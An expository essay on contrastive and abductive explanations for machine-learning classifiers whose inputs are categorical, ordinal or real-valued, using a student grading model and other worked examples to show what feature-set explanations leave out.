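# Contrastive explanations for models with multi-valued and continuous input features

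## What a contrastive explanation is

A contrastive explanation answers a question of the form "why P rather than Q?" For a machine-learning model, P is the output it gave for some input, Q is an output it did not give, and the usual answer is a short list of input features whose change would have led to Q. Suppose a bank's model turns down a loan and the applicant asks why it was not approved. The answer might be "income". How much that helps depends on the values income can take. If the model records income only as low or high, the applicant knows the one change that was possible. If the model takes an amount in pounds, the applicant learns that income matters, but not how much more would have been enough, or even whether it had to be more. Most of the difficulty in explaining models whose inputs include categories, ordered grades or real numbers comes from not knowing which new value would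 have changed the output.

### The fact and the foil

In the question "Why P rather than Q?", the philosopher Peter Lipton called P, the event that occurred, the fact and Q, the event that did not, the foil. The survey *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) illustrates why the foil matters with the example of Elizabeth, who has opened a door. "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the foil is leaving the door closed, but a poor one if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, since being hot would explain that just as well. Lipton wanted the fact and foil to have largely similar histories so that their differences stand out, an idea he made more precise in his Difference Condition. He also held that contrastive questions are generally easier to answer than plain "why P?" questions.

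According to *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021), contrastive explanations are easier because they can leave out whatever the fact and foil share. A relevant degree helps explain why a firm hired someone rather than not hiring them, but not why it hired them rather than another candidate with the same degree.

When a model sorts inputs into more than two classes, we have to choose a foil. Jacovi and colleagues always use one particular class, asking, for example, why the model labeled a biography "dentist" rather than "accountant", or rather than "surgeon". In much of the logic-based literature, the foil is any class other than the actual one. The choice makes no difference when there are only two classes, but it can change the answer completely when there are six, as an example below will show.

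### Two kinds of feature set

The features are numbered 1 to *m*, and $\varphi$ is the set of all of them. Each feature *j* has a domain $\mathbb{D}_j$, the set of values it can take, such as {red, blue, green} for a car's colour or every real number from 0 to 10 for an exam mark. The feature space $\mathbb{F} = \mathbb{D}_1 \times \dots \times \mathbb{D}_m$ contains every combination of values. A classifier is a function $\kappa$ that assigns one class to each point of that space. The instance $\mathbf{v} = (v_1, \dots, v_m)$ is the input whose output somebody wants explained, and its class is $c = \kappa(\mathbf{v})$.

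Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, proposed the definition of a contrastive explanation that later logic-based work has largely kept. Take a set of features $\beta$ and consider the condition

$$\exists \mathbf{x} \in \mathbb{F}.\ \Big[\bigwedge_{i \in \varphi \setminus \beta} (x_i = v_i)\Big] \wedge (\kappa(\mathbf{x}) \neq c)$$

A set of features $\beta$ is a weak CXp if at least one input with the same values as the present input on every feature outside $\beta$ gets a different class. Any such input is a witness. A weak CXp is a CXp if no proper subset of it is also a weak CXp. CXp stands for "contrastive explanation", but "contrastive feature set" describes it better because it is only a set of features.

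Its counterpart answers the plain question "why P?" A set of features $\alpha$ is a weak AXp, or weak sufficient feature set, if

$$\forall \mathbf{x} \in \mathbb{F}.\ \Big[\bigwedge_{i \in \alpha} (x_i = v_i)\Big] \rightarrow (\kappa(\mathbf{x}) = c)$$

A set of features $\alpha$ is an AXp if fixing the values of its features keeps the class the same, whatever values the other features take, and no proper subset of $\alpha$ is enough to do this. AXps are also called abductive explanations, sufficient reasons or PI-explanations. Darwiche and Ji (2022), in *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations*, call CXps necessary reasons.

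An explanation is minimal if no feature can be removed from it, even if other explanations have fewer features. An instance can therefore have one CXp with a single feature and another, disjoint from the first, with four. An AXp must hold for every input that shares the listed values, whereas a CXp requires only that some change to the listed features changes the prediction. Other changes to those features may leave the prediction the same.

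### A model that grades students

Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2023), in *Delivering Inflated Explanations*, use a small grading model that is convenient because anyone can check it by hand. A student has four marks, each from 0 to 10: a quiz *Q*, an exam *X*, homework *H* and an optional research project *R*, which counts as 0 if the student skips it. The final score is

$$S = \max(0.3Q + 0.6X + 0.1H,\ R)$$

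and the grade is A from 9, B from 7, C from 5, D from 4, E from 2 and F below that. The instance is the student with $(Q, X, H, R) = (5, 10, 5, 8)$. The weighted sum is 1.5 + 6 + 0.5 = 8, the project mark is also 8, so *S* = 8 and the grade is B.

A CXp answers the question of why the grade is B rather than any other. With the other features fixed, the weighted sum is 0.3*Q* + 6.5, so a quiz mark of 10 brings it to 9.5, which is an A. {Q} is therefore a CXp, with (10, 10, 5, 8) as a witness. Raising *R* alone to 9 also gives an A, so {R} is a CXp too.

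Changing *X* and *H*, even together, never changes the grade. The exam mark is already at its maximum, full marks for homework would raise the weighted sum only to 8.5, and however far both marks fall, the project mark keeps *S* at 8. Any set that can change the grade must therefore contain *Q* or *R*. Because {Q} and {R} each suffice, no larger set is minimal, so they are the only CXps.

If *Q* is fixed at 5 and *R* at 8, the grade is B whatever the other two marks are, because the weighted sum cannot exceed 1.5 + 6 + 1 = 8.5 and *S* cannot fall below 8. If either *Q* or *R* is also freed, an A becomes reachable, so {Q, R} is an AXp. Izza and colleagues find it by going through the features in some order, freeing each in turn, and fixing it again if the grade could then change. {Q, R} is the only AXp for this student. A set that omits *Q* lets the quiz mark rise to 10, and a set that omits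 *R* lets the project mark rise to 9. Either change would give an A, so every AXp must contain both features. The procedure therefore returns {Q, R} in any order, although Izza and colleagues say that a different order would yield a different AXp.

### Why the two kinds determine each other

A hitting set of a collection of sets is a set that shares at least one member with each of them. Ignatiev and colleagues proved that, for any instance, the CXps are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the AXps, and vice versa. In the grading example, {Q, R} is the only minimal hitting set of the collection containing {Q} and {R}, and the minimal hitting sets of the collection containing only {Q, R} are {Q} and {R}.

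To see why this holds in general, suppose $\beta$ is a weak CXp but shares no feature with some AXp $\alpha$. Then the features in $\alpha$ stay fixed while those in $\beta$ change. Since $\alpha$ guarantees the class, no witness can exist, which is a contradiction. Every weak CXp therefore hits every AXp. Conversely, suppose $\beta$ is not a weak CXp. Then no change to the features in $\beta$ changes the class, so the features outside $\beta$ guarantee it. Those features form a weak AXp, which contains an AXp that $\beta$ misses. So the weak CXps are the hitting sets of the AXps, and taking the minimal sets on each side gives one direction of the theorem. The other direction follows by exchanging the roles of AXps and CXps. *On Logic-Based Explainability with Partially Specified Inputs* (2023) uses a similar pair of lemmas to extend the result to inputs with some values missing.

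The original proof instead treats the instance as a list of statements, such as "feature 1 has value $v_1$", and adds the claim that the class is not *c*. Together, these are inconsistent. A minimal group of the statements that is still inconsistent with the added claim is an AXp, and a minimal group whose removal restores consistency is a CXp. Raymond Reiter had established the hitting-set relation between such groups in the 1980s, for the diagnosis of faulty systems, so Ignatiev and colleagues could reuse it and the algorithms others had built on it.

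The short argument holds however many values a feature has. It requires only that the number of features be finite, so that every weak set contains a minimal one. The conference version of *From Contrastive to Abductive Explanations and Back Again* (2020) nevertheless requires real-valued features to be divided into intervals first. Izza and colleagues drop this requirement and state the duality for ordered domains that may be infinite.

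Because of this duality, a program that can list one kind of set can derive the other. A feature belongs to some AXp exactly when it belongs to some CXp (*Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, 2022), so *X* and *H* appear in neither kind of explanation for this student. A single feature is a CXp on its own exactly when it appears in every AXp.

Ignatiev and colleagues also listed every AXp and CXp for instances from six tabular datasets, using ensembles of small decision trees. Typically, the CXps outnumbered the AXps and had fewer members, often just one. They suggest that users may prefer CXps because smaller explanations are easier to understand. I would trust that inference for yes-or-no features but much less for marks out of ten, where {Q} is short partly because it omits the new quiz mark.

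### One target class instead of any other

The student with a B might ask "why not an A?" or "why not a C?" Ignatiev and colleagues call an explanation *targeted* if it has one specified foil, and *basic* if its foil is every class but the actual one. The targeted definition replaces $\kappa(\mathbf{x}) \neq c$ in the condition for a CXp with $\kappa(\mathbf{x}) = q$, where *q* is the foil. To find a targeted CXp, they start with all features free to change, then try fixing each in turn to its value in the instance. They keep it fixed if the remaining free features can still be set to yield *q*. The features left free at the end form the explanation.

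Working through the grading model for each foil gives the following.

| Foil | Targeted CXps | A change that works for each |
|---|---|---|
| A | {Q}; {R} | *Q* to 10; *R* to 9 |
| C | {Q, R}; {X, R} | *Q* to 1 and *R* to 6; *X* to 8 and *R* to 6 |
| D | {X, R} | *X* to 4 and *R* to 4 |
| E | {X, R} | *X* to 2 and *R* to 2 |
| F | {Q, X, R}; {X, H, R} | all three to 0, in either case |

The exam mark is irrelevant to "why not some other grade?", but it appears in an answer for every grade below B. Homework appears only in an answer for F. The basic CXps are the same as those for A, because A is the only grade that can be reached by changing a single mark, so they leave out the lower grades. Someone who wanted to know why this student did not get a C would learn nothing useful from {Q} and {R}.

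The duality theorem covers only basic CXps. For the foil C, the minimal hitting sets of {Q, R} and {X, R} are {R} and {Q, X}, and neither is an AXp for the grade B. Holding the project mark at 8 guarantees only that the grade is not a C; it could still be an A. Darwiche and Ji build on this by treating "not the target class" as the decision to explain. The necessary reasons for that decision are the targeted CXps.

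### Two values, and more than two

If every feature in a CXp has two possible values, the feature names alone specify how to change the prediction. A witness must differ from the instance in each of these features, since otherwise a smaller set would have been enough, and each feature has only one other value. So there is exactly one witness, found by flipping them all.

The argument fails when a feature has a third value. Darwiche and Ji describe an admissions classifier that rejects an applicant with an SAT score below 1450, a medium grade average, a failed essay and a failed interview. The grade average can be low, medium or high, while the other features have two values each. {SAT, essay} is a CXp, and changing both reverses the decision. {Grade average, essay} is also a CXp, but changing both reverses the decision if the average becomes high and not if it becomes low.

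In the grading example, the set {Q} allows infinitely many changes to the quiz mark, most of which leave the grade at B. Lowering the mark keeps the grade at B because of the project, and raising it to 8 gives *S* = 8.9, which is still a B. The grade becomes an A at *Q* = 25/3, or about 8.33. The CXp includes neither this threshold nor the direction of the change.

### Contrastive and counterfactual

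A counterfactual explanation has the form "had the input been like this, the output would have been that". It describes a changed case, whereas a CXp lists features. Every CXp has a witness, which is such a changed case. Darwiche and Ji consider a common definition on which a counterfactual explanation is an input of another class that differs from the instance in as few features as possible. The features that differ then form a CXp of the smallest size. If all features have two values, these counterfactuals and the smallest CXps match one to one. With real-valued marks, every quiz mark from 25/3 to 10 gives a different counterfactual, but all of them correspond to the single CXp {Q}.

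In *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026) use a stricter notion of a counterfactual. They follow the philosophers' reading of "if it had been that A, it would have been that B", which requires B to hold in all the closest cases where A does. A single witness cannot show this, so they define an explanation that pairs a CXp with a witness and a set of unchanged features that guarantee the new class over a whole region of inputs. They prove that the minimal sets of changed features are the same as before.

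The names do not reliably match these distinctions. *Why This and Not That* (2025) reserves "contrastive" for answers to "why P, but not Q?". It describes the work of Darwiche and of Ignatiev and colleagues as, broadly, a search for counterfactual explanations, although Ignatiev and colleagues call their sets contrastive. Darwiche and Ji note that the definitions are not always compatible. A method's output is a safer guide than its name. The output may be a set of features, a single changed input, or a set of values for each feature, as with the general necessary reasons of later work.

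## Why a list of differing features does not explain the outcome

One way to answer "why P rather than Q?" is to compare the actual case with a case whose outcome is Q and list the features on which they differ. The second case may be real, such as another student, or hypothetical, such as the witness behind a CXp. A difference-based definition takes the list of feature names as the explanation and omits their values. When features have many possible values, the list can be correct and still not show which values would have produced Q.

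### The new values are missing

In *A New Class of Explanations for Classifiers with Non-Binary Features*, a follow-up to their earlier work on necessary reasons, Ji and Darwiche (2023) describe a model that judges whether patients are susceptible to a disease. Its features are age (under 55, or 55 and over), weight (under, normal or over) and blood type (A, B, AB or O). Susan, a patient in the older group, is overweight and has blood type A, and the model judges her susceptible. One CXp is her age, since the model would judge her not susceptible if she were under 55. The other is {weight, blood type}, because changing both can reverse the judgment while changing only one cannot.

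There are two other weights and three other blood types, so the two features can change together in six ways. Ji and Darwiche also describe a second model that gives the same judgment on Susan and has the same CXps for her. They state some of the results below, and the rest follow from the conditions they derive for each model.

| New weight | New blood type | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|
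| under | B | susceptible | not susceptible |
| under | AB | susceptible | not susceptible |
| under | O | not susceptible | susceptible |
| normal | B | susceptible | susceptible |
| normal | AB | not susceptible | susceptible |
| normal | O | not susceptible | susceptible |

Three of the six changes reverse the first model's judgment and two reverse the second's, but no change reverses both. Susan would still get the same explanation from either model: her age, or her weight and blood type.

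Defenders of CXps can reply that a CXp is only meant to guarantee that at least one change works. The missing values are also easy to supply, because a program that finds a CXp has to establish that a witness exists and could print one.

Printing a witness helps. Suppose Susan learns that normal weight and blood type O would have reversed the first model's judgment. She now knows one change that works, but she cannot tell from one example which parts of it were essential, so she could easily draw the wrong lesson. Normal weight with type B would not reverse the judgment, so normal weight is not enough to make a change of blood type count. Being underweight with type O would reverse it, so normal weight is not required either. Ji and Darwiche's remedy, which a later section covers, is to attach a set of values to each feature.

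### Direction and distance are missing

For the student with marks (*Q*, *X*, *H*, *R*) = (5, 10, 5, 8), who got a B, the quiz mark appears in an answer to "why not an A?" and in an answer to "why not a C?" It must rise to at least 25/3 for an A, whereas for a C it must fall below 5/3 while *R* falls below 7. The project mark must also rise for an A and fall for a C.

As Izza and colleagues point out, the grading model is monotonic, meaning that a higher mark never lowers the grade, and the grades have an order. A student who knows this, and knows which grade is the foil, can work out the direction of the change. Many models that score loans or exams behave this way or could be built to, and for those I think the missing direction is a minor fault.

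The reply works only with both pieces of knowledge. If the foil is "any other grade", the answer {Q} does not show whether the other grade is higher or lower. Many models also have no such order. *Why This and Not That* includes a decision tree that sorts irises into three species by the length and width of their petals. The tree classifies a flower with petals of 2.45 cm or less as setosa, rather than versicolor or virginica. For one versicolor flower in the test data, wider petals would have led to virginica. Neither species is "more" than versicolor, so one cannot tell from the foil alone whether a measurement should go up or down. Blood types have no order, so a change from one to another is neither up nor down.

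Even a correct direction may not be enough. In the grading example, {X, R} is an answer to "why not a C?", "why not a D?" and "why not an E?" In all three cases both marks must fall, and only the distance differs:

- For a C, *X* must be below 8.33 and *R* below 7, with at least one of them still at 5 or more.
- For a D, both must be below 5, with *X* at least 3.33 or *R* at least 4.
- For an E, *X* must be below 3.33 and *R* below 4.

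A student who hears "lower exam and project marks" has received the same answer to three different questions.

### Two cases differ in too much

So far the comparison case has been hypothetical, and the definition of a CXp has kept the list short by requiring every feature on it to be needed. But people often ask about two real cases, such as why the first student got a B and a second student got an A. Suppose the second student has marks (9, 9, 9, 9.5). The weighted sum is 9, the project mark is 9.5, and the grade is an A.

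The two cases differ on all four marks, so the list of differences contains every feature. This usually happens with real-valued features, because two cases rarely have exactly the same value for any of them. Two people will normally share many answers to twenty yes-or-no questions, but they probably won't match on any of twenty measurements taken to several decimal places.

We can find out which differences matter by copying marks from the second student to the first. Copying *R* gives an A whatever else we copy, because an *R* of 9.5 is enough on its own. If *R* stays at 8, the results are as follows.

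| Marks copied | Weighted sum | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| none | 8.0 | B |
| *Q* | 9.2 | A |
| *X* | 7.4 | B |
| *H* | 8.4 | B |
| *Q*, *X* | 8.6 | B |
| *Q*, *H* | 9.6 | A |
| *X*, *H* | 7.8 | B |
| *Q*, *X*, *H* | 9.0 | A |

Copying the A student's quiz mark to the B student is enough to raise the B to an A, but copying the homework mark alone is not. The B student did better on the exam, so copying the exam mark along with the quiz mark loses the A. Copying the homework mark as well restores it. It would therefore be misleading to present all four differences as contributions to the better grade, because the exam mark works against it and whether the homework mark matters depends on what else has changed.

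Comparing with a more similar student can shorten the list. A student with (9, 10, 5, 8) also gets an A and differs only in the quiz mark, so the list of differences is just {Q}. This comparison fits Lipton's requirement that fact and foil have largely similar histories. But a student with (5, 10, 5, 9) is an equally good comparison and gives {R}. Deciding which cases are close enough requires a measure of distance, and there may be no such student in the class anyway.

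Another option is to compare the reasons for the two outcomes rather than the cases themselves. In *Modeling Contrastiveness in Argumentation*, Borg and Bex do this for systems that decide which of a set of conflicting arguments to accept. They distinguish several questions that all look contrastive. If John got a loan and Harry did not, one may ask why John got it *despite* Harry being refused, or why he got it *given* that Harry was refused. The first answer might be that John earns more than 100,000, and the second that only one loan was available and John came first. For the "despite" question, they take the arguments that explain the fact and remove those that explain the foil. For the "given" question, they keep only the arguments that explain both.

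Removing shared members works well for arguments, which either belong to a set or do not, but it works badly for marks. The only AXp for the first student's B is {Q, R}, with *Q* = 5 and *R* = 8. One AXp for the second student's A is {R}, with *R* = 9.5. If we treat "*R* = 8" and "*R* = 9.5" as different reasons, subtraction removes nothing, and it never will unless two values match exactly. If we subtract only the names, *R* disappears and {Q} remains, even though the project mark was one of the two marks that would have given the first student an A. Borg and Bex did not design their definition for numerical features, so this is not a criticism of their use of it, but set difference cannot be applied to such features unchanged.

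### Lipton and Miller on differences of degree

In *Making a Difference*, Lipton asks why a spark normally explains a fire and oxygen does not, when both are among its causes. One possible answer is that the spark was a change and the oxygen a standing condition. Lipton's Difference Condition instead requires an explanation of why P rather than Q to cite a cause of P that has no corresponding event in the history of not-Q. A corresponding event is, roughly, one that would stand in the same relation to Q as the cause stands to P. If one barn burned and another did not, and both had oxygen, the oxygen does not explain why only one burned.

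The condition also works for causes that rarely produce their effect. In a well-known example, Smith gets paresis, a late complication of syphilis, and Jones does not. Most people with syphilis never develop paresis, so Smith's syphilis did not make paresis likely. But Jones never had syphilis, and nobody gets paresis without it. Smith's syphilis therefore explains why he, rather than Jones, got paresis.

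This is more demanding than listing differences, because the thing we cite must be a cause. The exam mark fails as an explanation of why the second student did better, since a lower exam mark does not cause a higher grade. The trouble comes with the word "absence". Syphilis is present in Smith's history and absent from Jones's. The second student has a quiz mark of 9, and the first student has a quiz mark too, of 5. Whether the corresponding event is absent depends on how we describe it:

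- "Got a mark on the quiz" is true of both students, so it explains nothing.
- "Got exactly 9" is true only of the second, but it wrongly suggests that 9 is special.
- "Got at least 25/3" is true only of the second, and it is the threshold that matters for the first student with the other marks as they are.

The second and third descriptions both satisfy the condition, and the third makes a good explanation. We can use Lipton's condition to establish that a difference of the right kind exists once we have chosen a description, but the threshold has to come from the model.

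Tim Miller, a computer scientist, restated the condition for structural causal models, in which equations determine each variable's value from the values of others. In his version, an answer to "why P rather than Q?" gives two sets of values for the same variables. The first set contains their actual values, which form part of a cause of P. The second contains different values, which form part of a cause of Q in some altered version of the situation. The answer therefore excludes any feature that plays no part in causing either outcome.

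This is a clear improvement for many-valued features because the answer now includes the values. A pair that contrasts a quiz mark of 5 with one of 10 shows what would have to change and in which direction. But it still gives only one alternative value for each variable. The student learns that 10 would have been enough, but not that 8.4 would also have been enough or that 8 would not.

### Comparing reasons in a logic

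*Why This and Not That* also takes Lipton as a starting point, but requires separate answers to "why P?" and "why not Q?" and makes them as similar as possible. Its input is a pair of cases, *S* and *S′*, where the fact holds of the first and the foil of the second. The output consists of three formulas. Two of them, $\theta$ and $\theta'$, state the contrast, and the third, $\chi$, states the context the cases share. They must satisfy

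$$S \models \theta \wedge \chi \models \text{fact} \wedge \neg\,\text{foil}, \qquad S' \models \theta' \wedge \chi \models \neg\,\text{fact} \wedge \text{foil}$$

where $\models$ means "guarantees". So $\theta$ and $\chi$ must be true of the first case and together sufficient for its outcome, and likewise $\theta'$ and $\chi$ for the second. Among all such triples, the definition picks the shortest overall, and among those, the one with the longest shared context.

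Take three statements *p*, *q* and *r*, and suppose that the fact is "exactly two are true" and the foil is "exactly one is true". In the first case *p* and *q* are true, and in the second only *p* is. One solution has $\theta = q$, $\theta' = \neg q$ and the shared context $\chi = p \wedge \neg r$. The change in *q* changes the outcome because *p* is true and *r* is false in both cases. A list of differing features would include *q* but omit this context.

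The definition applies to any suitable logic, so we can apply it to the two students. Suppose the available statements are "*Q* is at least 20/3", "*R* is at least 7" and "*R* is at least 9". The shared context is then that *R* is at least 7. The first student got a B because *Q* is below 20/3 and *R* is below 9, and the second got an A because *R* is at least 9. This explains the difference in grades much better than {Q, X, H, R} does. It leaves out the exam and homework marks and makes the direction of the difference clear, and each half of the explanation holds whatever the unmentioned marks are.

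Which answer is shortest depends on which statements are allowed. If exact marks are allowed as well, the first student's B follows from *Q* = 5 and *R* = 8, and the second student's A follows from *R* = 9.5. This answer uses three statements instead of four, so a rule that picks the shortest answer picks the exact marks. Izza and colleagues make a similar criticism of AXps, arguing that it is less insightful to say that a patient is 1.825 m tall than that the patient's height is between 1.75 m and 1.84 m. Preferring short answers is reasonable when every statement is equally informative, but statements about numbers are not.

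The answer is also easy to misread as advice, because a condition that guarantees a B can fail without changing the grade. If the first student raises the quiz mark to 7, the condition "*Q* is below 20/3" no longer holds, but the weighted sum is only 8.6 and the grade is still a B. *Why This and Not That* distinguishes reasons from changes, and defines a separate problem for each when there is only one case. In its example, a classifier calls a large bird with a beak pouch, a white body and webbed feet a pelican rather than a seagull. The smallest change that would make it a seagull is to remove the pouch and make the bird small. The shortest pair of reasons, however, describes a small seagull with no pouch and a *grey wing*. The bird has no grey wing and would not need one, because a small bird with no pouch, a white body and webbed feet is also classified as a seagull.

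When features are yes-or-no and the foil is simply "not the fact", the features that the version about changes flips form a CXp of the smallest possible size. But flipping "the quiz mark is 5" gives only "the quiz mark is not 5", which does not guarantee an A.

In its case studies, *Why This and Not That* deals with numbers by turning them into yes-or-no statements first. It takes the thresholds from decision trees, which is sensible, since a tree tests nothing else. For the versicolor iris mentioned above, three of the statements are

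- *p*₁: the petal length is at most 2.45 cm,
- *p*₂: the petal length is at most 4.75 cm,
- *p*₃: the petal width is at most 1.65 cm.

According to the formulas, the flower is a versicolor rather than a virginica because *p*₃ is true, in a context where *p*₁ is false and *p*₂ is true. Petals wider than 1.65 cm would have made it a virginica. The accompanying prose instead gives a petal *length* of more than 4.75 cm as the change that would have done so. This appears to be a slip, because under the formulas for the two species, a flower with *p*₂ false and the other statements unchanged is still a versicolor. The example shows how much work it takes for a reader to translate a list of true and false statements back into measurements.

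Thresholds raise two further difficulties. First, statements about the same measurement are not independent. A petal cannot be both at most 2.45 cm long and longer than 4.75 cm, but propositional logic allows that combination unless somebody adds a rule against it. Second, many models have no fixed thresholds. In the grading model, the quiz mark required for a weighted sum of 9 depends on the other marks. It is 25/3 if the exam mark is 10 and the homework mark is 5, but 9 if both of those marks are 9.

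### What it means for a number to be absent

The Contrastive Explanations Method (CEM) explains a model's classification using both the features that are present and those that are absent. According to Seldon's *CEM*, the documentation for a software implementation, a *pertinent positive* consists of features whose presence is minimally sufficient for the model to give the same class, and a *pertinent negative* consists of features that must be absent for it to keep that class. *Model Agnostic Contrastive Explanations for Structured Data* (Dhurandhar, Pedapati and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a patient with a cough, a cold and a fever. These symptoms are the pertinent positives, and they fit both flu and pneumonia. Chills and mucus are the pertinent negatives, and their absence points to flu.

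The idea came from work on images, where it makes sense because "absent" means "background", and the background is easy to see. In a picture of a handwritten digit, the background pixels are 0 and the ink is close to 1. Adding ink to a 4 can turn it into a 9, so the missing stroke is a pertinent negative. Removing ink until only a faint outline of the 4 remains gives a pertinent positive.

Absence has no obvious meaning for features such as income or body temperature. The original method assumed that all features were positive numbers and that 0 was the least interesting value, which Dhurandhar and colleagues call a strong implicit assumption. Their version for tabular data replaces 0 with a *base value* $b_j$ for each feature *j*, the value that carries the least information. Ideally the user chooses it. Otherwise, the method uses the median for a real-valued feature and the most common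 value for a categorical one. The median resists outliers and, as one would want, is 0 for a feature that is usually 0. They use the most common category because they consider rare values more interesting. For example, most people in a set of health records do not have cancer, so having it stands out.

A pertinent negative is then the closest input of another class in which no feature has moved nearer to its base value:

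$$|x_j - b_j| \geq |v_j - b_j| \quad \text{for every feature } j$$

For a pertinent positive, the inequality is reversed, the class must stay the same, and the search is for an input with as few features as possible away from their base values. In one example, a model has rejected a loan application. The pertinent negative shows that the model would have accepted it if the applicant had had more money in a checking account, a lower installment rate and no dependants. Two of those changes are decreases, which a base value of 0 would have ruled out.

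So the new version can express more, but what counts as an explanation now depends heavily on the base value. The student with marks (5, 10, 5, 8) is an example. Suppose all four marks have the same base value.

| Base value | Changes allowed | Grades within reach |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No mark may fall | A, but nothing below B |
| 6 | *Q* to 5 or less, or 7 or more; *X* to 2 or less; *H* to 5 or less, or 7 or more; *R* to 4 or less, or 8 or more | A, and lower grades after a large fall in *R* |
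| 10 | No mark may rise | Lower grades, but not A |

The model and the student are the same in every row. With a base value of 0, the method can explain why the grade is not an A but not why it is not a C. With a base value of 10, it can explain why the grade is not a C but not why it is not an A. With a base value of 6, it can explain both, but it excludes the easiest way to get a C, which is to lower the exam mark to just under 8.33 and the project mark to just under 7. Both changes bring a mark closer to 6, so they do not count as moving away from the base.

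Susan's case is worse. Suppose normal weight and blood type O are the most common values in the data, which makes them the base values. Each of the three joint changes that reverse the first model's output then moves at least one feature to its base value, so none of them can be a pertinent negative, even though {weight, blood type} is a CXp.

Every set of marks also probably carries some information. A student with 6 for everything gets a C, and a student with 0 for everything gets an F. Dhurandhar and colleagues similarly remark that an image model may confidently assign a blank picture to some class. Only the mark for the optional project can literally be absent, and the grading model records a skipped project as 0, the same as a project that earned no marks.

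These objections do not apply where a feature has a real background value to measure from. A doctor who enters the normal value of a blood test as its base value will get explanations about departures from normal, which is probably what the doctor wants. Seldon likewise stresses domain knowledge, calls inferring the value from training data naive, and recommends its implementation mainly for images and for tables without categorical features. The danger is that a user may accept a default without noticing that it has ruled out some of the answers. *Learning Global Transparent Models Consistent with Local Contrastive Explanations* (2020) builds yes-or-no features from pertinent positives and negatives and then learns a simpler model from those features, so the choice of base values affects that model as well.

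### What a definition has to state

This answer to "why not an A?" avoids these problems for the student with the B: "With your exam mark at 10 and your homework mark at 5, any quiz mark from 25/3 to 10 would have given you an A, whatever your project mark." It is longer than {Q}, but each addition provides useful information.

It identifies the foil, without which a reader could not tell whether the quiz mark has to go up or down. It gives the new values, which show the direction and size of the change. It also specifies that *any* of those values would change the outcome, whereas a CXp guarantees only that some value would. If a definition guarantees only a single working example, the statement should make that clear. If the definition restricts the changes it considers, as the CEM does with its base values, the statement should include the restriction, since a different one could have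 produced a different answer.

Finally, the answer includes which of the other marks must stay the same. The project mark can be anything, because it can only raise the score, but the homework mark must stay the same. With a quiz mark of 9 and no marks for homework, the weighted sum is 8.7 and the student is back to a B.

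## Describing the features: values, order and permitted changes

An answer such as "any quiz mark from 25/3 to 10" relies on quiz marks stopping at 10. The grading formula does not contain this limit and would also compute a grade from a mark of 18 or −3. So before any search, somebody has to specify which values each feature can take, whether those values have an order, which combinations can occur, and which changes the person concerned can make.

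This description specifies which inputs are *possible*, meaning that they could describe somebody, and which of those are *reachable* from the instance. For example, a 40-year-old applicant is possible, but a 60-year-old applicant cannot become one. Explanations may be false if the search includes impossible inputs, and may be true but useless as advice if it includes unreachable ones.

### Types, limits and steps

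A program cannot infer a feature's type from its values, as Audemard, Lagniez and colleagues (2024) point out in *Deriving Provably Correct Explanations for Decision Trees*. For example, a table may record colours as 0 for red, 1 for yellow and 2 for green. A program that treats this column as a quantity will place yellow between red and green, and may propose a colour of 1.5. The description of the data therefore has to state each feature's type.

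A grade average recorded as low, medium or high is an ordinal feature. Its values have an order, so an explanation can suggest raising it. But coding them as 0, 1 and 2 also implies that the two steps are equally large, which may not be true.

For a categorical feature, the description should also specify whether the list of values is complete. Audemard and colleagues contrast the colour of a traffic light with the colour of a shirt. If the data contain only red, yellow and green, the list is probably complete for the traffic light but probably not for the shirt. This choice affects what counts as possible and how many explanations there are.

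Numerical features need limits. A student with 5 for the exam, 5 for homework and no project would need a quiz mark of about 18.3 to bring the weighted sum to 9, and a search without an upper limit will return that mark. *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (Ustun, Spangher and Liu, 2018) studies whether people refused by a linear model have recourse, meaning that they can change their inputs and get approval. If no feature has a limit, everyone has recourse as long as at least one feature can change, but if all features have limits and one of them cannot change, some people may have no recourse. Ustun and colleagues suggest loose limits where the true ones are uncertain, to avoid wrongly declaring a change impossible. Some answers will then require unrealistic changes, such as a rise in income from \$50,000 to \$1 million, though an audit that measures the difficulty of each change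 will expose them.

The permitted changes also depend on a feature's step size. For example, a person with five credit cards cannot reduce them to half a card. In the grading example, an A requires a quiz mark of at least 25/3 (about 8.33) if the other marks stay the same. The lowest quiz mark that earns an A is therefore 8.4 if the teacher marks in tenths, 8.5 in half marks and 9 in whole marks.

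### One category spread over several columns

Many models accept only numbers, so programmers often replace a categorical feature with one yes-or-no column for each value. This is called *one-hot* encoding. Blood type A becomes (1, 0, 0, 0) in the columns for A, B, AB and O. The four columns allow sixteen combinations, but only four describe a blood type. The model will still return a class for a patient with two blood types or none.

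Changing Susan's blood type from A to O alters two columns, since one must go to 0 as the other goes to 1. A search that treats the columns as separate features may find that setting the A column to 0 is enough to reverse the judgment, and will report a smaller change that no patient could make. The columns have to change as a group. If $z_1, \dots, z_k$ are the columns for one feature, the rule is

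$$z_1 + \dots + z_k = 1, \qquad z_i \in \{0, 1\}$$

A similar-looking rule from Ustun and colleagues lets users restrict a search so that at most one column of a chosen group may change. This works for "change your savings account or your pension, but not both", but it would rule out every valid change of blood type.

The rule that the columns sum to 1 also fails when one value has no column of its own. Programmers often leave out one column and represent its value by zeros in all the others. Several examples in PyXAI, a Python library that explains models built from decision trees, use data from COMPAS, a system that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. The data shown in PyXAI's *Contrastive Reasons* have five columns for ethnic origin, and some defendants have a 0 in all five. The data also have one column for being over 45 and another for being under 25, so defendants between those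 ages have a 0 in both. The sum for each of these groups of columns must be *at most* 1, because requiring exactly 1 would rule out real defendants.

The same choice separates complete lists of values from incomplete ones. If the list is incomplete, a feature may have none of the listed values, so the rule is again "at most one". Audemard and colleagues prove that a program can then list all minimal contrastive explanations of a decision tree in polynomial time. If the list is complete and has three or more values, the number of explanations can grow exponentially.

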